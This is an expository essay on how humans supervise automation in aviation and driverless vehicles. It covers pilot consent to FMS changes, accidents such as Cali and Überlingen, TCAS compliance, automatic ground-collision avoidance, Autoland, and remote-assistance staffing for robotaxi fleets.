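Pilots generally like to approve automated actions before they happen. Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999) built on their earlier survey of 206 airline pilots, which compared management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted toward management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical. About 78 percent said automation had surprised them at some point.

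Being able to refuse an action helps only if the pilot notices something wrong with it. The same is true of being able to veto one under management by exception. Stopping an action already under way can be awkward. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) reports that more than 75 percent of the problems pilots described in overriding automation involved reprogramming it. Taking manual control caused far fewer difficulties.

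### When consent breaks down

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested how well consent works as a safeguard. In the study, 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, which was a reason to refuse or correct what the automation was about to do.

In a goal conflict, the instruction itself was wrong. It might break another rule that applied to the flight or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the airplane. In an implementation conflict, the instruction was sound, but the automation did less than the pilot expected, did more, or did the task in an unexpected way.

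The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so consented to actions they would probably have refused had they understood them. They were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, which they missed most often when the automation did more than they expected.

A runway change on the 757 shows how this can happen. Suppose a controller tells the crew to cross a certain point at 10,000 feet, then moves them to a parallel runway. When the pilot enters the new runway, the FMS also deletes the altitude limits for the descent. Its designers assumed that the pilot would want a new descent path, because a runway change often means landing in the opposite direction. But with a parallel runway, the controller still expects the airplane to cross the point at 10,000 feet. The pilot checks that the display shows the right runway and confirms the change.

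According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check for the results they expect instead of scanning all the instruments. This habit would catch automation that did too little, since the new runway would be missing from the display, but it is much less likely to catch an extra change that the pilot has no reason to look for.

Nearly 25 percent of pilots who opened an FMS page with the information they needed to detect one error still missed the error. Olson blames the layout, which was full of similar-looking numbers. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice when an automated datalink system behaved wrongly. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it.

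Pilots who loaded datalink instructions automatically were less likely to notice some conflicts, such as an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the airplane climbed unexpectedly, they were slow to correct the climb or tried the wrong remedy, such as looking for a fault in the autopilot.

Olson's (1999) dissertation on this research, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also links missed conflicts to high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question an instruction. The link to low trust in automation is harder to explain, since one would expect distrust to encourage checking.

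The experiment may overstate how vigilant pilots normally are. Every descent contained a conflict, so any pilots who realized this had good reason to look for one. On an ordinary flight, nearly everything the automation proposes is harmless.

Asking for consent can still help when pilots are poor at detecting problems. In the earlier example of an action worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, acting at once yields +1 on average. A pilot who approves every good action but stops only half of the bad ones raises the average to 7 − 3 = +4, compared with +7 for a perfect reviewer. However, the benefit comes entirely from the problems pilots detect. If they miss nearly every case in which the automation makes an extra change, asking for consent gives almost no protection in those cases, and the designer needs another safeguard.

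### Cali, 1995

On the night of December 20, 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending toward Cali, Colombia. The airport lies in a long, narrow valley between mountains up to 14,000 feet high. The controller, who had no radar, cleared the flight to Cali and asked the crew to report passing Tulua, a radio beacon north of the airport. The captain took this as permission to fly straight to Cali and entered a direct route.

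The FMS then did more than the pilots expected and removed every waypoint between the airplane and Cali from the display, including the Tulua beacon. Aeronautica Civil found no evidence that either pilot noticed this until they had passed the beacon.

About a minute after the captain's entry, the controller offered a different runway, which the crew could approach directly from the north. The captain accepted and asked for a lower altitude right away. The crew had to descend quickly and prepare for a new approach while trying to find a beacon that was no longer on their map.

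The captain asked to fly directly to Rozo, a beacon near the end of the runway. The approach chart labeled it "R", and one of the pilots entered R in the FMS. When investigators repeated this entry, the FMS listed 12 beacons with that identifier, nearest first. The first was Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá, about 132 miles east-northeast of Cali. Rozo was not on the list because two Colombian beacons could not share an identifier in the database. A pilot could find it only by typing its full name.

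The new route was now pending. In the investigators' simulation, the dashed white line ran off the map to the east-northeast, although the airport was to the south. One of the pilots executed the change, and the airplane turned left toward the mountains while still descending. It flew east for about a minute before the crew turned right to rejoin the approach, but by then high ground lay between them and the runway. A ground warning sounded 13 seconds before the cockpit recording ended. The airplane hit a mountain at about 8,900 feet, and 159 of the 163 people on board died.

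American's rules required pilots to verify the coordinates of a new waypoint and obtain the other pilot's approval before executing a course change. Aeronautica Civil concluded that the crew did neither, mainly because they had put themselves under pressure to complete the approach in too little time. The crew had no time limit for confirming the pending route, but the airplane was descending and they were trying to land. They could have gained time by abandoning the approach, and the investigators listed the crew's failure to do so among the probable causes.

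In a recent course, American had already taught more than 95 percent of its pilots about a similar crash near Kathmandu in 1992, in which the crew also kept working with the FMS when confused about their position. Aeronautica Civil concluded that warning crews about relying too much on automation is not enough, because they may not apply the warning when they are busy.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much to blame the automation. All four official probable causes concern the crew's performance. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995* lists the deleted waypoints and the mismatch between the chart and the FMS only as contributing factors. Olson gives more weight to the machine's inability to question an ambiguous command. A human navigator would probably have asked why the crew wanted to turn away from the airport.

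A designer could, for example, require a second confirmation when a new waypoint is more than 100 miles from the destination and the airplane is already on its approach. Pilots sometimes have good reasons to turn away, such as a storm, so this would cause some nuisance holds, but they should be rare if the rule applies only late in the flight.

Boeing had already developed a software change that kept the intermediate waypoints on the display, but this airplane did not have it.

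### TransAsia 235, 2015

The crew of TransAsia Airways Flight 235 shut down the wrong engine even though the cockpit display showed the correct one and the second pilot asked for a cross-check. The airplane, an ATR 72 with two propeller engines, took off from Taipei's Songshan Airport on February 4, 2015. One captain was the pilot flying, and a second captain was the pilot monitoring, who checks the instruments and supports the pilot flying.

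The crew could have stopped earlier, during the takeoff roll, when the pilot monitoring pointed out that a system that manages engine power during takeoff was not armed. The pilot flying chose to continue, and the system armed seven seconds later. Nothing enforced the condition that the system be armed for takeoff, and *TransAsia Airways Flight GE235* (2016), the investigation report by Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council, found that the airline had not clearly documented that pilots must reject a takeoff if the system does not arm.

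As the airplane climbed through 1,200 feet, the same system feathered the right propeller, turning its blades parallel to the airflow so it no longer produced useful thrust. The probable cause was a faulty soldered joint. The left engine, engine 1, was still working.

| Seconds after the warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The display shows the procedure for a failure of engine 2 |
| 5 | The pilot flying announces pulling back engine 1; the pilot monitoring replies, "wait a second cross check", but the lever has already moved |
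| About 30 | The pilot flying pulls engine 1 back further while the pilot monitoring confirms that engine 2 has failed |
| 46 | The fuel lever for engine 1 is in the shut-off position |
| 89 | The pilot monitoring realizes that both engines have lost power |
| 102 | The crew moves the fuel lever for engine 1 out of the shut-off position to restart it |
| 109 | The pilot flying recognizes the mistake |
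| 117 | The airplane rolls steeply to the left, and its wing then hits a taxi on an overpass |

The airplane crashed into the Keelung River, and 43 of the 58 people on board died. It had never climbed above about 1,630 feet, so there was too little height left to restart the engine and recover.

The Aviation Safety Council concluded that the crew had not followed the procedure for identifying the failed engine before acting. Neither pilot got the relevant information about the state of both engines from the other, and the pilot flying did not respond properly to the pilot monitoring. The council judged that the crew could have prevented the accident by steadying the airplane, identifying the failed engine, and then following the procedure for it.

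The pilot monitoring correctly said that engine 2 had failed, and the pilot flying answered "okay" but left engine 1 at reduced power. About 15 seconds later, the crew cut the fuel to engine 1. The cross-check had confirmed which engine failed, but to catch the mistake, the pilot monitoring also needed to check which lever the other pilot was holding.

Workload and training also mattered. The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot three seconds after the warning, which left less capacity to deal with the failure. The crew had skipped a required briefing before takeoff. Examiners had previously noted that the pilot flying had trouble with emergencies, including engine failures on takeoff, and the council found that the airline had not dealt with this risk effectively. The council's recommendations to the airline mostly concern training, compliance with procedures and internal oversight.

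An interlock could prevent pilots from cutting the fuel to one engine while the other engine's propeller is feathered. But if the running engine caught fire, the crew might need to shut it down anyway. A warning, or a second confirmation prompt showing that the other engine is not producing thrust, would leave them that option, though it would add a step when they may have only seconds to act.

These two accidents don't show how often cross-checks fail, because when one pilot catches the other's mistake, there is usually no accident to investigate. Still, Olson cites research suggesting that a second crew member catches relatively few errors made with automation, partly because both pilots understand the situation in similar ways and so tend to miss the same things.

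### Showing the consequences first

If pilots approve changes they don't understand, clearer previews might help. Hahn and Hansman (1992) tested this in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, with nine airline pilots in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. During simulated descents, the pilots received some flawed instructions among sound ones from air traffic control. Some of the flawed instructions sent the airplane into a thunderstorm, and others routed it to the wrong destination or to a waypoint from a different approach.

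Pilots received the instructions by voice, as text, or as the new route drawn on their map, which also showed the weather radar.

| | Voice | Text | Drawn on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed instructions caught at any point | 76% | 78% | 91% |
| Routes into storms caught immediately | 56% | 52% | 100% |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant, but the map's advantage in the second row was. Pilots eventually caught 96 percent of the routes into storms, so the map mainly helped pilots catch them sooner. This is valuable when time is short, because a pilot who finds the problem only after programming the FMS has already lost time.

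The pilots caught only 55 percent of the other routing errors. They caught significantly more of these with the map than with voice, but not significantly more than with text. The map can make a route through a storm obvious because the storm is on the same screen. But a pilot has to know or look up information that the map may not display to recognize that a waypoint belongs to the wrong approach.

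Automatic loading looked better in this experiment than in Olson's. Pilots caught 64 percent of routing errors when the FMS loaded the instructions automatically and 42 percent when they typed them in. There were too few cases to confirm the difference, and the keypad was different from a real cockpit's, which may have made typing harder than usual. The two results may still be compatible, since automatic loading could free pilots to think about the overall route while making them less aware of details such as the current altitude. Olson draws a similar distinction and concludes that automation can help or hurt, depending on how much work it saves and how much it reduces awareness.

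Both experiments date from the 1990s, and cockpit displays have improved since, so the experiments' percentages are better evidence about which kinds of error are hard to see than about how often pilots make them today.

At Cali, the FMS displayed a preview of the new route, but the crew executed it without checking its effect. The display also did not show terrain, so it gave no warning of mountains, even along parts of a route that looked correct. Aeronautica Civil urged the US Federal Aviation Administration to encourage manufacturers to add terrain to the display.

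A preview also has to include changes that the pilot did not request. In the runway change described earlier, the important change is the loss of an altitude limit, so a new line on the map would not be enough. The FMS could display "10,000-foot limit deleted" beside the execute button. Olson recommends telling pilots what the automation is going to do and why, using color or sound to draw attention to important information, and showing the vertical path as a picture instead of columns of numbers. Designers would have to use color and sound sparingly, or the signals would become nuisance alarms.

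Better previews can reduce misunderstandings, but they can't ensure that a pilot acts on what the display shows. On TransAsia 235, the display already showed the warning for engine 2, but the crew shut down engine 1.

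## Acting first and leaving the human a veto

Pilots generally prefer automation that gets their approval before acting, but some dangers leave no time for that. A designer can then let the machine act and give the person a way to stop it. The reactor depressurization timer gives operators two minutes to do so, while pilots usually have only seconds.

Aviation has reduced the pilot's role in steps. Airliners first carried a computer that issues commands to climb or descend, which the pilot has to carry out. On some newer aircraft, the autopilot carries them out unless the pilot intervenes. In some fighters, the computer pulls the aircraft away from the ground even if the pilot is unconscious.

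### Orders the pilot must fly

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defense against midair collisions, after air traffic control and the pilots' lookout. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time until each one is at its closest point, which is roughly its distance divided by the closing speed. Two airliners 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots are 20 seconds from their closest point.

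A "traffic advisory" typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest and only helps the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, a "resolution advisory" follows with 15 to 35 seconds left, depending on altitude. This is an order, for example to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate their orders so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

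The TCAS design assumes that pilots start to respond within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if the order then changes, according to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, a page on the aviation safety site SKYbrary. IATA, the airlines' trade association, instructs crews to disengage the autopilot and follow the order immediately unless this would endanger the aircraft. US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that delay or reluctance can cancel the protection. If the pilot does nothing, the airplane stays on its old path, so strictly speaking this is still management by consent, although the rules settle the pilot's answer in advance.

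TCAS issues many orders when nobody is in danger. Suppose one airplane is climbing to level off at 10,000 feet and another is cruising at 11,000. TCAS doesn't account for the planned level-off, so it can predict a collision. According to a Flight Safety Foundation article, two simple situations of this kind produced more than half of all resolution advisories in Europe. To reduce them, IATA recommends climbing or descending at no more than 1,500 feet per minute within 1,000 feet of the assigned altitude. At 9,500 feet, an airplane climbing at 2,500 feet per minute is 36 seconds from the other's altitude. At 1,500 feet per minute it is 60 seconds away, so TCAS is less likely to issue an order.

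TCAS also gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, where aircraft often fly close together and have little room to descend. On January 29, 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's crew had received a traffic advisory but no resolution advisory. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, wants lower limits and objects that legislation requiring only a feasibility study does not fully implement its recommendation. NASA's *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* collected pilots' opinions on changing low-altitude alerts in a newer system, ACAS Xa. Lower limits would warn crews of more real dangers but could bring more nuisance alerts during landing, when a sudden climb is most disruptive.

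### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance work had disabled a visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend, 43 seconds before the collision.

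Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the order to climb, but the crew kept descending. The controller could not see the TCAS orders and repeated the instruction to descend. The 757's crew obeyed TCAS and also descended. The two aircraft collided just below 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's crew had about half a minute to choose between the controller's instruction and the one from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise.

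The accident also shows why doing the opposite of an order can be worse than ignoring it. If one crew stays level, the other airplane's maneuver still separates them, but a crew that moves the opposite way can cancel the effect of that maneuver. Engineers later changed the software so that it can reverse the orders if both aircraft are climbing or both are descending, which helps only if the pilots obey the new orders in time.

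### How often pilots comply

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) measured pilot compliance with these orders for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization. The study used 12 months of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours and analyzed 1,176 initial orders that lasted at least 8 seconds. It compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the order in two ways.

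| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite to the order | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The strict method checks only whether the airplane has reached the required vertical speed. The lenient one allows for 5 seconds of reaction time and a normal acceleration. Suppose an airplane is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS issues a climb command. To pass, it must be climbing at 1,200 feet per minute or more. A pilot who responded exactly as assumed in the design would need about 10.6 seconds to reach that speed, and so would fail the strict test.

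Most of the "opposite" responses were probably slow. When TCAS ordered a climbing airplane to level off, 42 percent of responses counted as opposite under the strict method after 8 seconds, but 14 percent did after 16 seconds. Level-off orders made up 65 percent of the total, and many involved aircraft that would have stayed 1,000 feet apart anyway.

The results for climb and descend orders are more worrying. By either method, and even with more time, pilots correctly followed no more than about a third of them. Among close encounters with a descend order, the average vertical separation was 407 feet in the four cases where pilots followed it, 295 feet in the 12 where their response was too weak, and 60 feet in the two where they went the wrong way. These samples are tiny, but the pattern is as expected.

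Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Airline crews complied more often than business-jet crews (59 versus 40 percent by the lenient method), which suggests that training or company monitoring may matter. An earlier EUROCONTROL study, reported by Fortune (2015), found that roughly 25 percent of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action. The two studies may have defined a correct response differently, so the figures don't show that compliance has fallen.

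Smith et al. (2023) found that helicopter pilots in a simulator followed every order from a newer collision avoidance system within 5 seconds. But as in other simulator studies, the pilots were expecting trouble, so the radar data are a better guide to how pilots respond on ordinary flights.

Some crews have also turned off the orders in advance. Over 14 days, 696 of 122,068 airline flights spent at least 5 minutes at higher altitudes in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of these crews selected that mode by mistake.

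### Letting the autopilot fly the order

If pilots often respond late or weakly to collision-avoidance advisories, the autopilot could respond for them. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a European requirements document, proposes extending an Airbus system of this kind to all aircraft with TCAS.

Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes how the autopilot responds to collision alerts. A traffic advisory arms the autopilot's TCAS mode, and the display shows the crew that the mode is armed. If a resolution advisory follows, the autopilot flies the required climb or descent. Once the danger has passed, it starts returning the aircraft to the selected altitude. The pilots can take over and fly the maneuver by hand at any time.

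The pilots have the same number of seconds as before, but if they do nothing, the airplane now maneuvers. The autopilot also doesn't need 5 seconds to react. At 1,500 feet per minute, starting 5 seconds earlier adds about 125 feet of separation.

Airbus analyzed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews left the autopilot on during 91 percent of resolution advisories. If the autopilot always followed the advisory correctly and the remaining crews complied at the 55 percent rate, overall compliance would be about 96 percent. The 91 percent figure comes from the manufacturer and doesn't measure how much separation resulted.

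Airbus has a separate remedy for nuisance resolution advisories. When a traffic advisory comes as the airplane nears its assigned altitude, the autopilot reduces the climb or descent rate early, which should prevent a resolution advisory. An earlier article on this feature in Airbus' safety magazine describes nuisance resolution advisories as a recurrent side effect of TCAS.

Many crews still have to fly TCAS orders manually. As of September 2021, 33 percent of A330s and 31 percent of A320-family aircraft used the automatic mode, according to SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. Pilots who move between older and newer airplanes need to know both procedures and which one applies to the airplane they are flying.

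### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of US aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent them.

The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it acts at the last instant, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command says the system first prompts the pilot, takes over if the pilot does not act, and then returns control.

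A rough calculation shows why an automatic ground-collision avoidance system can't wait for the pilot's consent. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots needs about 5 seconds and roughly 480 meters of height to level out with a 5 g pull, ignoring the time needed to roll upright and start the pull. If the system waits until the last moment to begin, the jet is less than 3 seconds from hitting the ground on its current path. Giving the pilot 5 seconds to answer a question would use about 900 meters more, so the question would have to appear at nearly 1,400 meters. A pilot on a normal attack run may still be diving at that height and planning to pull up later.

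Acting late is therefore also the main protection against nuisance activations. The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their goals, after doing no harm and not interfering with the mission. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that doing no harm means, in part, that the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable. After more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a test program, engineers adjusted the predicted paths and height margins to reduce nuisance activations further, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

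The system made its first rescue soon after it entered service in 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a fraction of a second before the jet would have hit the ground. In 2016 a trainee passed out during a hard turn, and an instructor radioed for the trainee to recover. The system began the pull-up, and the trainee then woke and pulled harder. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that test pilots and engineers later met the trainee.

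The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. On December 2, 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said the system had saved at least that many and announced that Israel's F-16s will get it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy will also begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to a 2026 Aviation Week article.

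That is about one aircraft a year. A count of rescues leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and any harm from unnecessary recoveries, so it can't confirm the laboratory's estimate that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. Still, the individual cases are strong evidence for acting first, because an unconscious pilot could not have answered even a well-designed request for consent.

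### Landing when the pilot does not respond

Some small airplanes can land themselves if the pilot is incapacitated. A passenger can activate Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved in 2020, by pressing a button, or the system can engage by itself. It chooses a runway based on weather, fuel and terrain, broadcasts its plans by radio, lands, and stops the airplane. A pilot can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

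There is usually more time to act when a pilot has stopped responding than when an airplane is diving toward the ground, so designers can use a countdown. In one Garmin design, if the pilot has touched nothing for a while at high altitude, the display shows "ARE YOU ALERT?" Two stronger warnings follow at intervals of about a minute, and about a minute after the last one the airplane descends to where the air is breathable, though the timing varies by airplane. On airplanes with Autoland, an automatic landing can follow if the pilot still does not respond. Any sign of activity from the pilot stops the countdown. Early false alarms cause little disruption, since an alert pilot only has to press a button.

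Autoland's first complete emergency use was on December 20, 2025, in Colorado. A King Air turboprop with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen. Autoland engaged automatically and broadcast radio messages that the pilot was incapacitated, although both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. They left the system on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. Autoland landed the airplane safely near Denver.

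The emergency was real, but the pilots had a veto over Autoland and chose not to use it, so the event did not test the system with nobody able to take over. The operator cited the system's all-or-nothing design as one reason for leaving it on.

### The case against the veto

A person with a veto has to decide when to use it, which can be harder than doing the task. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), studied this problem in a proposed form of air traffic control. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep a safe distance from other aircraft, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong.

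Dekker and Woods gathered four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a static picture of a future radar screen. In the scenario, two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft lost its radio. Its altitude reports had also failed just after it began to climb, so nobody knew how high it was or where it would go.

One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft at once. Others objected that this would cause a "mad scramble" and might space the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. Asking every pilot to announce each maneuver would flood the controllers with messages. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft could push them into the path of those behind. A general warning would help little because nobody could say what the silent aircraft would do. The group never agreed on a plan, and one controller finally asked whether they had to do anything.

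Early intervention was hard to justify because there was little evidence, and it had to cover many aircraft because nobody knew which were at risk. Waiting would provide better evidence but leave less time, so controllers would have to give detailed instructions to a few aircraft in a worsening situation. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind and argue that training can't remove it. Experience may not help much either, because if a controller intervenes early and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the intervention was necessary.

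An alarm only shifts the decision about when to step in from the person to the machine. If the threshold is low, the alarm sounds before there is enough evidence to justify acting, and if it is high, the person takes over in the middle of a crisis. Either way, the system switches from fully automatic to fully manual, and the person has much the same choice as the King Air's pilots. Dekker and Woods would instead have the automation continuously show how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that the supervisor can ask questions and make small corrections before the situation becomes urgent.

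The study was small, and a group discussing a still picture is unlike one controller handling moving traffic. But the participants could not agree even without a time limit, so time pressure would probably have made the choice harder. The objection is strongest where a supervisor has to judge how well many others are coping, and weaker for Auto GCAS, where the pilot only has to judge one maneuver by one aircraft.

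### What a real veto needs

A veto is effective only if the person has time to use it, can see what the machine is about to do, and has an override that works.

If a display gave 5 seconds' notice and pilots took a median of 3 seconds to understand the situation and decide, about 15 percent would decide too late, according to the response-time formula used earlier with σ = 0.5. An override that works during the maneuver would still let those pilots intervene, provided the maneuver has not already done the harm.

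The original flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX met none of these conditions well. One faulty sensor could cause it to push the nose down, and it was not in the pilots' manuals. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch. They could also cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, but at high speed the backup hand wheel could be too hard to turn. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

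| System | Time to object | How the pilot sees what is coming | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot flying TCAS orders | Seconds, usually after a traffic advisory | The mode shows as armed, then the required vertical speed appears | Fly by hand |
| Auto GCAS | A few seconds at most | A prompt before the recovery | Pilot override |
| Autoland countdown | Minutes in some designs | Repeated warnings | Any response, or disconnecting the autopilot |
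| Original 737 MAX software | None before it acted | No warning | Trim switch, which stopped it only temporarily, or cutting the motor's power |

Even a usable veto can make a system less safe if people use it to stop correct actions, as the operators did at Three Mile Island. Suppose pilots override half of an automatic recovery system's false activations and 1 percent of its correct ones. If stopping a correct recovery does as much harm as allowing a false one, the override reduces total harm when more than about 2 percent of activations are false. If stopping a correct recovery does 100 times as much harm, the override reduces total harm only when more than two thirds are false.

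By this calculation, the override in a fighter that rarely pulls up without reason probably causes more deaths than it prevents. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR reports that an early test team let pilots override ground collision avoidance at all times because pilots insisted on final authority. NLR says testing and talks with other test pilots changed this attitude. The F-16's system still has an override. The calculation leaves out pilots who would refuse to fly with the system, or would switch it off, if they could not overrule it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended on avoiding nuisance activations, on recoveries that resembled what the pilots would have done themselves, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

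## One person answering for many machines

A flight crew supervises only the aircraft it is flying. Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks use remote assistance, in which a small group of people in distant offices answers requests from a whole fleet. This adds a delay to a hold, because a request may have to wait until someone is free to look at it.

### What a remote assistant decides

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. The replies, from Aurora (2026), Waymo, Zoox and others, describe broadly similar systems. A vehicle sends a request when its software encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its cars sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed, as an extra check.

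Zoox's remote assistants see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and also see the software's planned actions. Waymo's assistants do tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. May Mobility's assistants can approve a proposed maneuver that would take the car outside its pre-approved behavior, which is a hold by consent.

The car's software normally keeps control of the steering, brakes and speed, and it can delay or reject the advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Tesla's remote staff, however, can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report that Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote on the replies. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February it had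 used the tool only in training.

This division of work makes transmission delays less important. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its US centers and 250 milliseconds to its centers in the Philippines. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 meters in 250 milliseconds, which would matter a great deal to a remote driver but matters less to someone advising a car that can reject outdated advice. A person takes much longer than that to pick up the request, understand the scene and answer. Waymo puts the average total at "a matter of seconds".

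The car's ability to reject bad advice is an imperfect safeguard. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a remote assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A car requests help when its software is unsure, so the software may have trouble recognizing a wrong answer to the same question.

What the car does while it waits depends on the request. Waymo says its cars keep driving and resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Unlike systems that hand control back to a driver on board, these vehicles have to reach a safe state on their own. But a car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for an answer is not in a safe state. The legal scholar Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*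 that a system that pauses like this, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation.

### How a queue grows

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. This ratio can work because most cars need no help at any given moment, but it fails when requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them.

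If ten assistants each take 30 seconds per request, together they can clear 20 requests a minute. If 25 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 5 a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then will wait 15 minutes. Even if requests then fall to 10 a minute, the queue will shrink by only 10 a minute and take another half hour to clear.

Waits can be long even when the assistants have enough capacity on average, because requests arrive unevenly. Call centers estimate these waits with the Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. Let *n* be the number of assistants and *a* the average number who are busy, which equals the requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. The probability that a new request has to wait is

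P = *X* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)! + *X*), where *X* = (*a*ⁿ/*n*!) × *n*/(*n* − *a*).

The average wait is P multiplied by the handling time and divided by (*n* − *a*). For ten assistants who take an average of 30 seconds per request, the results are:

| Requests per minute | Assistants busy on average | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 10% | 1 second |
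| 16 | 8 | 41% | 6 seconds |
| 18 | 9 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 19 | 9.5 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 20 or more | 10 | Almost certain | Keeps growing |

Increasing the load from 16 to 19 requests a minute, a rise of less than a fifth, makes the average wait about eight times as long. A company that keeps its assistants busy 95 percent of the time therefore has almost no margin for additional requests.

Specialization also lengthens the queue. Waymo sends each request only to an assistant certified for that kind of task. If the ten assistants were split into two groups of five, with each group receiving 8 requests a minute, the average wait would rise from 6 to 17 seconds, because assistants in one group could be idle while cars waited for the other.

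### When every car asks at once

The Erlang C formula assumes that requests arrive independently, so that one car's request doesn't make another's more likely. This is reasonable for scattered problems such as a badly parked van, but wrong for a power failure, a flood or a software fault, which can make hundreds of cars send the same request at once.

Suppose 200 cars an hour need help. If they ask independently, the ten assistants are busy about a sixth of the time and almost no car waits. If all 200 ask at once, the assistants are just as busy over the hour, but the last car waits 10 minutes for its answer. Answering all of them within a minute would take 100 assistants, and 400 cars would need 200. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) proves that, in general, staffing for large batches has to grow in direct proportion to batch size, and that waits can be substantial even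 when the staff are idle most of the time.

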